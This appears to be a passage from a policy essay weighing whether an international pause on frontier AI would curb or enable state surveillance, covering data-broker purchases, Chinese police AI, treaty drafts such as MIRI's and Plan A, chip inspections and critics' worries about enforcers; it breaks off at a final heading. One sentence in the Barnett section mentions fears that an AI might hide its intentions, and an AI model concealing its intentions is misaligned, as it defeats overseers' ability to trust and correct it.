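The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police often need a judge's warrant to look through someone's private information. Patel says Americans have no such protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider. In at least one important exception, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get mobile phone location data from carriers. But, as TechSpot explains, the ruling does not explicitly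 cover location data that commercial brokers sell.

Apps and online adverts record where a phone has been. The companies behind them sell the records to data brokers, who combine them with other information and sell them on. An agency that would need a warrant to get a phone's movements from the carrier can buy similar records from a broker without one.

In January 2022 a group of senior advisers reported on this trade to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies and released part of the report in June 2023. The advisers found that the agencies were buying more and more data, including people's locations, but did not know how much they had, what kinds of data they had or what they were doing with it. The agencies also had no common position on what *Carpenter* required (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data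 Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, written for the privacy group EPIC). The advisers warned that such data now covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person for a reason (Washington Times, 2023). The agencies have since adopted a common framework for handling the data, which leaves each of them some flexibility (US Intelligence Community, *Commercially Available Information*).

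In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that the bureau buys data that can be used to track Americans. According to The Washington Times (2026), this reversed what his predecessor had told Congress three years earlier. Patel said that the purchases complied with federal privacy law and had produced valuable intelligence. Senator Ron Wyden called them a violation of the Fourth Amendment, while Senator Tom Cotton defended them. Uren (2026) wrote in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* that the risk of abuse had been theoretical but now felt more immediate.

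Intelligence agencies can also search Americans' messages without a warrant if they collected them while monitoring someone else. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them obtain foreigners' communications from US companies, including messages from Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) notes that the law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance can continue until court certifications expire in March 2027. The organisation backs the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill that would require a warrant to search for Americans' messages, except in emergencies. Wyden has urged Congress to pass it to close the data-broker gap as well.

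AI makes these old gaps more serious. McKenzie, who is Catholic, imagines the outcry if the FBI sent agents into a Chicago parish to record who attended. A model could work out the same people's religion from their financial records, and nobody in the church would notice. He adds that existing surveillance systems will become much more powerful over the next few years without another vote or much more money.

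### What happened when Chinese police bought AI

This shows only what governments could do. The best evidence on what happens when a government does use AI against protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). Among nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, the paper identifies 28,023 that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang Province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. The paper matches the contracts with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news reports recorded between 2014 and 2020.

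Police bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures normally vary, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to find out whether the AI then reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect most trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if AI caused protests. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot control. They compared how much similar protest-friendly weather raised unrest in places with more and less police AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. So if good protest weather brought eight extra incidents to a prefecture with average police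 AI, it would bring about six to a prefecture one standard deviation above average. Where police had bought cameras along with the AI, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools.

Police departments also hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs. This fits the idea that AI replaces people who do surveillance.

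The result is persuasive but not conclusive. Although the weather is close to random, the purchases are not, so the places that bought a lot of AI may have differed in some way that the researchers' checks missed. The estimate for AI without cameras is also rather imprecise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it would pass only a loose test of statistical significance, which chance alone would pass one time in ten. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

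They also found that repression helped the industry. Two years after winning a first contract from security agencies in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced nearly 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, which may help other governments buy the same tools.

Surveillance can also work without catching anyone, because people who think they are being watched tend to censor themselves. Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle has said that citizens "will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting". Schneier and Penney worry about the effect on society over decades. They point out that same-sex relationships became widely accepted partly because people could live differently, at first illegally, and show others that nothing terrible happened. If a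 society punished every breach of its current rules, it might never find out which rules were wrong.

Police can use facial recognition to identify people in a square, and language models may help them find out who wrote an anonymous post. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) argues from large experiments that websites should now assume someone can link pseudonymous users to their real identities at scale, and warns that governments could do this to dissidents and journalists. It also cites an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents searched public information on their own and built comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets. A commenter on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* suggested having a model rewrite posts in its own style before people publish them, though this wouldn't protect posts that are already online.

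Governments can also influence what AI tells people. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audits censorship in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how authoritarian control of information reappears in the limits developers put on their models. A chatbot can combine censorship with surveillance, because whoever runs it can both choose what people hear and record what they ask. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems enable authoritarianism by design, drawing on material about repression in Xinjiang and about British police.

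### Existing AI may be enough

The Chinese police bought their facial recognition before ChatGPT existed. If the technology did reduce protest, then AI far short of superintelligence can help a government suppress dissent. This seriously weakens the case for a frontier pause as a way to prevent mass surveillance.

Quintin Pope made a similar point in the 2023 debate on pausing AI. He wrote that a government in an unfree country could have AI read everyone's communications and decide whom to imprison. Because most people carry smartphones, the AI could also listen to much of what they said aloud. He thought this probably required less ability than GPT-4 had, and that the main obstacles were collecting the data and building the computer systems to process it. Models have become much better since then, which strengthens his argument. Lovely also thinks the necessary capabilities already exist,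 although Amodei has presented AI surveillance largely as a danger of future systems.

A pause would not take existing models away. Open-weight models are the hardest to control, because people who have downloaded one can keep running it even if its developer objects or a treaty forbids it. Patel expects that by 2028 open-weight models will be able to do any surveillance that the best models of early 2027 can do. He admires Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance, but thinks such refusals can only delay a determined government.

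A pause might make surveillance cheaper for a while, because developers who could not use their chips to train bigger models could use more of them to run existing ones. A broader treaty that limited the supply of chips could raise the price. Inspectors might also notice a very large surveillance system, because at Patel's rates the cameras would send ten billion tokens to the models every second, which would take big data centres to process. But inspectors would need the power to ask governments what their police were computing, and there is no obvious reason for a treaty about superintelligence to include that power.

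### What stronger AI would add

Pause advocates can reply that a government can know what people are doing without being able to control them. East Germany watched its people very closely and still fell. Patel mentions that border guards at the Berlin Wall in 1989 refused to shoot people trying to leave, but AI guards might not refuse.

Mass surveillance creates a lot of work even before anyone makes an arrest. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 300 million are organising opposition to the government. A model that correctly flags 99% of the organisers, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, would produce 9,900 correct names and about 3 million wrong ones. If each name takes ten hours to check, the whole list would occupy 15,000 investigators for a year. A large dictatorship could find that many, but some of them might warn a friend, leak the list or lose a file on purpose. The government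 could punish everyone on the list without checking, but it would then need far more guards and would make millions of enemies. AI that could reliably investigate each case by itself would remove most of these obstacles, and a pause might prevent anyone from building it.

A pause would not protect people from every kind of automatic punishment, because a computer can block a bank card or a train ticket without being very intelligent. Schneier and Penney describe the case of Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a surveillance system recognised his face at a major intersection and displayed it on a large electronic billboard, with his name, his identity number and a message that he was untrustworthy. Penalties like this could deter many people without any robot police. Stronger AI would matter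 more for tasks that still need judgement or force, such as investigating a secret network, running a prison or breaking up a crowd that is no longer afraid.

Advocates of a pause could also argue that racing will make governments want more surveillance. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* predicts that fear of terrorism and war will drive governments to adopt it, because technology lets small groups do more damage, which makes it more valuable to catch them before they act. If frontier AI made it much easier to build a biological weapon, for example, voters might accept monitoring that they would otherwise reject. A pause could keep that fear from growing. But enforcing a pause would also give governments a reason to watch people, so this argument supports a pause only if the treaty would need less monitoring than the dangers it prevents would lead to.

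A pause might also help lawmakers, because surveillance laws would be easier to write if the technology stopped advancing for a few years. Schneier and Penney want bans on facial recognition, limits on how long companies and governments can keep data, and rules against the most invasive uses of AI. But a legislature can require a warrant for purchased location data without waiting for a pause, and a government that wants to use existing AI against its opponents is unlikely to restrain itself during one.

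The surveillance argument supports privacy laws much better than it supports a pause. Surveillance that existing AI makes possible adds to the risk of tyranny with or without a treaty, so it should not count as a risk specific to racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 20% risk of lasting unchecked rule, and that 8 percentage points of this come from surveillance with AI that governments already have. A pause could then remove at most 12 points, and the treaty's own risks would have to be weighed against that reduction. The real split is unclear, but the Chinese evidence suggests that the share from existing AI is not small. A pause could still prevent AI from replacing the investigators, guards and officials who act on what the cameras record.

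## What treaty inspectors would check, and how far they would intrude

A treaty would also bring some surveillance, and the amount depends on what inspectors need to see. Counting chips in very large data centers would hardly affect ordinary people, but reading what people ask an AI or restricting what scientists may study would affect a great many. Advocates have now published proposals detailed enough to compare.

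### The strictest draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the US and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would last until someone could build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades.

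The draft limits how much arithmetic training can use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures groups of chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
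| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Legal only in a declared, monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. These chips would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do a modest training run, but an illegal run would take too long to be practical.

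The treaty's upper limit on training compute is below what developers had already used. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models, but the treaty would stop better chatbots from appearing.

Inspectors would work in the data centres permanently. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the computations to check that the operator had described them honestly. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. For a training run between the two limits, the developer would have to show the inspectors all its code and data, and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors.

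A country could also demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country. If the treaty's governing council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Countries that tried to build superintelligence, including those that had never joined, could face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of their chips or military strikes. The draft forbids using such attacks to take territory or change a government.

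Most owners of large data centres would keep their chips where they are. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Finding those smaller clusters would be the intrusive part. One article of the draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years. Officials would go through several years of sales records, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, watch the black market and pose as chip dealers. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, so the search would extend to some university departments and start-ups.

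### Controlling research as well as chips

The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers build the same AI with fewer chips. The restrictions cover research on more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. An international office would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

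Each country would need an agency to punish violations. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research.

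That is a tiny fraction of the population, but the intrusion on those people would be severe. A scientist in a free country could face punishment for publishing an idea about algorithms. The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and the precedents they cite are not very comforting. US law treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb. Until 1996 the US also used arms export rules to restrict private work on cryptography, which now protects ordinary people's bank accounts and messages.

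### Plan A and the case in Persuasion

In July 2026 a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a looser arrangement called Plan A. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of that scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

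The two governments would first order the few companies that make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to secure data centres that auditors from both countries could inspect. The forecasters estimate that tracing would find 98.5% of the chips. Companies would keep training new models below a capability ceiling that both governments raised together. The governments would hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans while researchers, helped by AI, worked out how to make superintelligence safe.

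If a country had 10 million chips, the missing 1.5% would let it hide 150,000. The forecasters calculate that a secret project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason they want to finish within a decade or two.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research. Companies would have to publish their methods so that others could catch up, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous lines of work. The plan would still ban training new open-weight models after 2030. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, Lifland (2026) said that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate either Plan A or a stricter deal like MIRI's.

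*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), a shorter case for a treaty in the online publication Persuasion, calls for a worldwide ban that countries would enforce with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, compares the ban to the "trust but verify" approach to nuclear weapons. He gives no training limit or cluster size, so it is hard to say how intrusive his treaty would be.

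### Why advocates expect a light burden

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors at these companies could record new chips before anyone could hide them.

The largest data centres are also hard to conceal, since they use as much electricity as a small city. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras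 to check that none are removed.

Governments already accept this sort of inspection in other industries, and hardly anyone outside those industries notices. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Countries that joined the chemical weapons treaty have declared 97 former production sites to its inspectors. In the US, every commercial nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector.

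The precedents are better evidence that governments will agree to inspections than that inspections will work. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to check some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the systems it needs do not exist yet. If the light methods failed, governments would have to accept an ineffective treaty or make it more intrusive.

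### Alexander's reply to the "global panopticon" objection

Several critics said Plan A would create an Orwellian dystopia or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that it would mostly mean more paperwork for chip factories, their customers and data centres. Regulation can do harm directly, by making something scarce or expensive, and indirectly, by giving the state a reason to expand its powers. He expects the direct effect to be a price increase of a few percent for AI chips, which already get about 30% cheaper each year for the same computing power.

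For the indirect effect, Alexander compares AI chips to Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug that some people abuse. US factories that make it and pharmacies that sell it must register and submit to inspections. The rules are very annoying to doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not produced a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would take the chip industry from about as regulated as the average US industry to more strictly regulated than 95% of them.

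He also argues that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could secretly use that many. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to tax it for a while or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s.

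Alexander concedes that the ban on new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom. He thinks the loss may be small, since companies may stop giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train. He adds that governments already monitor a great deal, and that the Trump administration introduced several similar chip controls in January 2026 with little public protest.

This is a good answer to people who imagine police searching homes for graphics cards, but the comparison with Xanax is less reassuring about privacy. Pharmacies have to record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the system tracks patients as well as factories. A similar record for AI would show who used it and perhaps what for, and people tell chatbots much more than they tell a pharmacist.

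### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

Defenders of chip controls often cite uranium, which governments have monitored for decades without spying on the public. The best rejoinder comes from an AI hardware expert who was a leading adviser to the US government on chip export controls. The expert argues on LessWrong that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure that a power station is not diverting its fuel to a bomb without knowing what anyone does with the electricity.

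AI chips, like electricity, have many uses. The same chip can help design a drug, translate a private letter or train a dangerous model, so an inspector who wants to stop only the dangerous uses has to find out what the chip is doing. The adviser spent months looking for a technical method that would identify those uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He still thinks some export controls are justified, along with rules that make sellers check who their customers are, but he objects to controlling the whole supply.

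The strength of this objection depends on what inspectors are trying to catch. If they only want to catch large training runs, they may not need to read anything private. With 2025 methods, chips training a model must exchange far more data than chips running one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training while still letting models run. Some researchers propose another check, based on the fact that a fixed model's answers can be reproduced exactly from a small record of about 2 megabytes per million tokens. A large training run would exceed the resulting limits on data or computation at least a millionfold. Neither method has been tested against a government determined to cheat, but both suggest that the adviser is too pessimistic about this one task.

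His argument is much harder to answer once running a model is itself dangerous. An inspector would then have to distinguish a student's chemistry question from a terrorist's, or ordinary programming from work on a more powerful AI, and measuring how much data passes between chips would not help. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on the use of AI would be more invasive than controls on training. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough to help much in creating superintelligence. That judgement already looks out of date. By late 2026 the AI Futures Project was recommending limits on using new models for AI research, and Amodei wanted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use them that way.

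### Who could read what people ask an AI

Plan A has a more specific privacy problem. 1a3orn's *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would tap data-centre networks, so governments could read people's exchanges with AI as plain text. If AI ends up running most of the economy, as the forecasters expect, the taps would expose nearly everything that businesses, politicians and private citizens do.

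The plan calls for consumer AI services that keep no record of what users type, but 1a3orn says it would cap the computing power for these services at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. The cap would be 100 million for services with weaker, probabilistic protection and 100 billion for those with none. If the world reached all three caps, about one millionth of its AI computing would have the full protection. 1a3orn also says the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either government from leaving the deal, but little to stop either from dropping the protection later.

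One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse if the race continued, and that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. This concession is important because it means the most intrusive parts of Plan A are optional. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* is less persuasive about the network taps, which Krier, another critic, had raised. It says that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would also let the public and other countries see the code that trains AI. But a government that has to demand access each time faces delay, lawyers and possible publicity. A permanent tap would remove those obstacles, much as cheap AI removes the cost of reading intercepted messages.

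### How a narrow treaty could widen

Critics expect inspectors to move from large data centres to ever smaller machines, and this could happen quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a given AI falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. To keep the same protection, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16 H100s would have to look for clusters of about 5 after one year, about 2 after two years, and for less than a single chip after three.

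The search could then reach ordinary hardware. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that some gaming graphics chips can do part of the work of data-centre chips. One of MIRI's drafters thinks the best of them are probably less than ten times weaker than an H100. On that estimate, the three-year limit would be about six gaming cards or fewer, which a keen hobbyist might own. Linking such cards together wastes much of their power, so the danger might arrive later than this estimate implies. Plan A's reassuring figure would also fall. A model that needs 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers today would need 0.2% to 0.4% of them after three years of such progress, though that is still millions of devices and very hard to hide.

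This is why the MIRI draft restricts research. If the restrictions slowed progress so that training needed only a sixth less compute each year, the limit would take about 15 years to fall from 16 chips to one. The rules that intrude most on scientists would therefore help keep inspectors away from everyone else. But a few people with ordinary computers might still find a better method, and to catch them a government would have to watch far more people than the staff of the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

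Plan A assumes that methods will improve and aims to finish before inspection stops working. Alexander says that preventing this progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Publishing every company's methods might speed up progress, though, and leave less time. Miotti warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years, and he sees this as a reason to act quickly. It also raises the question of what governments would do with the inspectors once monitoring no longer worked.

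Counting chips at factories and checking large data centres for illegal training runs would put a few companies under close watch and leave the public alone. MIRI's hardware rules come fairly close to this at first, apart from the search for small clusters, but its research rules do not. Plan A's hardware checks are narrow and it places fairly few limits on research, but as written it could expose a lot of private AI use.

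The inspectors' powers could also grow without a new treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training limits, reduce the permitted cluster size or extend the research restrictions in an emergency. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved them. Legislatures could resist by writing a minimum cluster size into national law, forbidding inspectors to read users' messages, and setting a date when the powers expire. But each of these protections would make the treaty less effective, because a treaty that cannot extend to smaller machines as dangerous AI becomes able to run on them will eventually stop preventing it.

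## The critics' answer: whoever enforces a pause controls AI

A treaty that put only a few companies under close watch and left the public alone could still threaten freedom if the officials directing the inspectors used it to decide who may have powerful AI, or to build such AI themselves. Critics of a pause have described several ways this could happen. Some would apply to almost any pause, others only to one that lasts for decades or does not cover everyone.

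### Deciding who gets chips

The hardware adviser who compared AI chips with uranium argued in 2025 that whoever ran a system of chip controls would necessarily have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and would cover something almost everyone needs. An official who can grant or refuse AI chips has some influence over every hospital, bank, newspaper and political party that relies on AI. The adviser thought it especially dangerous to set up such a system while democracies were weakening, because a leader who wanted to stay in power for good could take it over.

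Governments have abused this kind of power before. From 1935 a Mexican state company called PIPSA controlled the supply of newsprint, and for decades the government could favour friendly newspapers and withhold paper from critical ones without needing a censor to read the articles. India's government also rationed newsprint, and its 1972 policy limited newspapers to ten pages. Publishers sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the limit for violating free speech. But three years later the government declared a state of emergency and censored the press directly, so the court had protected newspapers only while the government was willing to obey it.

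Defenders of a treaty can reply that a limit on training is much milder than rationing. The MIRI draft would leave most chips with their owners, who could run existing models for any customer they liked. A body that can forbid an enormous training run, but can't move chips from one hospital to another, has much less bargaining power.

How much control a pause gives its enforcers depends on the details. Plan A, the proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, would let chip makers sell only to licensed customers. Officials would gain little influence if anyone who met published conditions got a licence automatically, but a lot if they could refuse one without giving reasons. The MIRI draft would make operators switch off any chips whose work the inspectors can't identify. An inspector who wanted to hurt a company could claim not to understand what its chips were doing. The company would need a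 quick way to appeal, because a few months without its chips could ruin it even if it eventually won.

### Exemptions for armies and intelligence agencies

A government could ban companies from building frontier AI but keep building it in secret. In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a national security exemption as one way a pause could go wrong, because it would move AI work from civilian companies to the military.

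An exempt project would also become more valuable during a pause, because its rivals would stop improving. Suppose, in the crude model of a coup given earlier, that a secret project runs 2% of the world's AI. It can overpower everyone else once each of its copies is more than 49 times as strong as each of theirs, since 0.02 × 49 = 0.98, the share that everyone else runs. In a race it might never gain that lead, because its rivals would be improving too. But if a pause froze the rivals and the project's AI doubled in strength every year, each copy would be 32 times as strong as one of theirs after five years and 64 times after six. These numbers are invented, and doubling for six years in secret would be hard. Still, a pause that exempted one country's military could do more to create a monopoly than no pause would.

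Rival states have a strong reason to refuse each other such exemptions. Neither the US nor China would gain much from a promise that left out the other's military. They would also need a way to check that the other was complying. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme, partly because the convention had no inspectors to catch it. The AI treaty drafts do provide for inspectors, and a large data centre is harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

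A purely national ban lacks this protection because no foreign government is there to insist on it. The summary of Sanders and Casar's US bill says no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence, and it doesn't mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. US courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law excludes the federal government. Congress would therefore be wise to name the Pentagon in the bill if it wants the ban to apply there.

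### A ban "until proven safe"

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, raised a different problem in October 2025. He criticised the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, particularly its condition that a ban should last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely.

Ball worries about how anyone would meet that condition. Researchers probably can't establish that superintelligence is safe without working on AI that comes close to it, and the ban forbids that work. Governments might therefore authorise a single project to build superintelligence and forbid everyone else to. If the project succeeded, the governments behind it would have the world's only superintelligence as well as their armies and police. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, discusses the dispute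 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* on his site thezvi. He describes Ball as offering a choice between building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible and accepting a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power".

At least two US senators are willing to consider state ownership of AI. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and suggest ways for the government to oversee superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation (congress.wiki).

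Scott Alexander, the blogger who later defended Plan A, replied that people can usefully declare a goal before they agree on how to reach it, as opponents of slavery did. He also doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even such a ban would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said people had been right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

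Ball also conceded that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only "we shouldn't do this ever", because his concern was the "until proven safe" part. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have objected anyway.

Ball's distinction between a permanent and a temporary ban makes sense. A permanent ban needs no authorised project because nobody is ever supposed to build superintelligence. Under a temporary ban, though it looks more moderate, somebody has to do the research that would end it, and whoever does this gets a head start. Alexander and Tegmark gave good reasons for signing a statement of principle, but they didn't settle who would be allowed to do that research.

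Ball's argument is weaker where it assumes that only one developer could have permission. Plan A's shared ceiling would let researchers at many companies study each new level of AI before anyone went higher. Mowshowitz also thinks that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, so the realistic test is whether the risk has become acceptably low, as with most other technologies. It might be possible to meet that standard without building a superintelligence first. But at the end of Plan A, the two governments would have to decide who could go beyond the level of the most brilliant humans. The difficulty would return then, since they would create an authorised project after all if they picked one developer.

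### Temporary halts that never end

In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. A legislature might pass such restrictions deliberately, or keep extending a ban it had meant to be short. Regulators might also make the rules so strict that nobody could comply. Barnett's example of an extended ban is Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident, when the government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out.

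He expected an AI pause to go the same way, because people worry that an AI might hide its intentions, and nobody knew how to prove that it wasn't doing so. He doubted that developers could provide such proof within decades if the law demanded it. He also thought ending a pause would become more frightening the longer it lasted. Chips would keep improving, so developers could suddenly train much more powerful models once it ended, and politicians who saw this coming might prefer to extend the pause again.

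Barnett's examples include short halts too. Biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and later resumed them, and the US ended a 2014 moratorium on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. Many bans that lasted have not harmed freedom. Countries have prohibited human cloning for decades without becoming police states, and Germany's elected parliament voted for the nuclear phase-out by a large majority. So an indefinite ban on AI threatens freedom only if it takes more and more coercion to maintain, which is plausible because training gets cheaper every year.

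One pause supporter, replying to Bostrom, accepted that no realistic worldwide pause would have a fixed length, and argued that it should end when there is a worldwide consensus to end it. That position is coherent, but those who hold it can no longer offer the reassurance that the enforcing body's powers would be temporary.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a conversation in which a pause advocate became more wary of pausing after talking with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs. Antra argued that politics would make a pause virtually impossible to lift, and also thought that no regulation of AI training could last more than three or four years before somebody broke it. Both could be true if a ban stayed in law and held back developers who obeyed it, while governments and well-connected companies quietly ignored it. This might be worse for freedom than either a pause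 that worked or no pause.

The pause advocate replied that a plan like Plan A, worked out in advance, would be harder for politicians to hijack than a law they wrote in a panic after an accident. Antra warned that professional politicians would "string you along and devour you at the key moment". The advocate is probably right that an early plan is better than a late one. But the people who wrote the plan wouldn't be in charge of carrying it out, and no one in the conversation explained how they could stop a government from changing it.

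An expiry date would help a little, because a legislature would have to vote to continue the pause. The US Congress put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed only in 2020.

### Halts that bind only some developers

A pause also changes who is ahead. In the 2023 debate, Quintin Pope expected power to spread if a halt bound all the leading companies, and to concentrate if it bound only half of them. For example, if the leaders halted for six months, a rival that had been twelve months behind would then be six months behind. If two companies were level and only one halted for six months, it would end up six months behind the other.

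Pope tentatively guessed that slower progress in chips would also spread power, by reducing the advantage that large organisations get from owning more of them. He even thought that AI regulation might reduce centralisation on average. Surveys suggested that people in richer Western countries were more pessimistic about AI, so those countries might regulate more strictly and let others catch up. He said he didn't want people to use the word "authoritarianism" to attack every AI rule. He worried most about rules that created lasting inequalities in who could use the best AI.

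His argument about countries is less comforting than his argument about companies. If Western developers stop and a dictatorship catches up, power is spread more evenly around the world, but people living under that dictatorship may be worse off. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same debate, expected a Western pause to drive the least cautious researchers to countries with looser rules. Illegal laboratories could also stay in the West and rent chips abroad.

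Belrose pointed out that a pause could also favour some developers even if everyone stopped training at the same time, because most proposals in 2023 would have let chip makers keep improving their products. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. Whoever had bought the most chips by the end of the pause could then leap ahead of everyone else. The newer proposals mostly deal with this by controlling chips as well as training, but that gives the enforcing body more of the power that worries the hardware adviser.

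### Would worldwide enforcement mean permanent tyranny?

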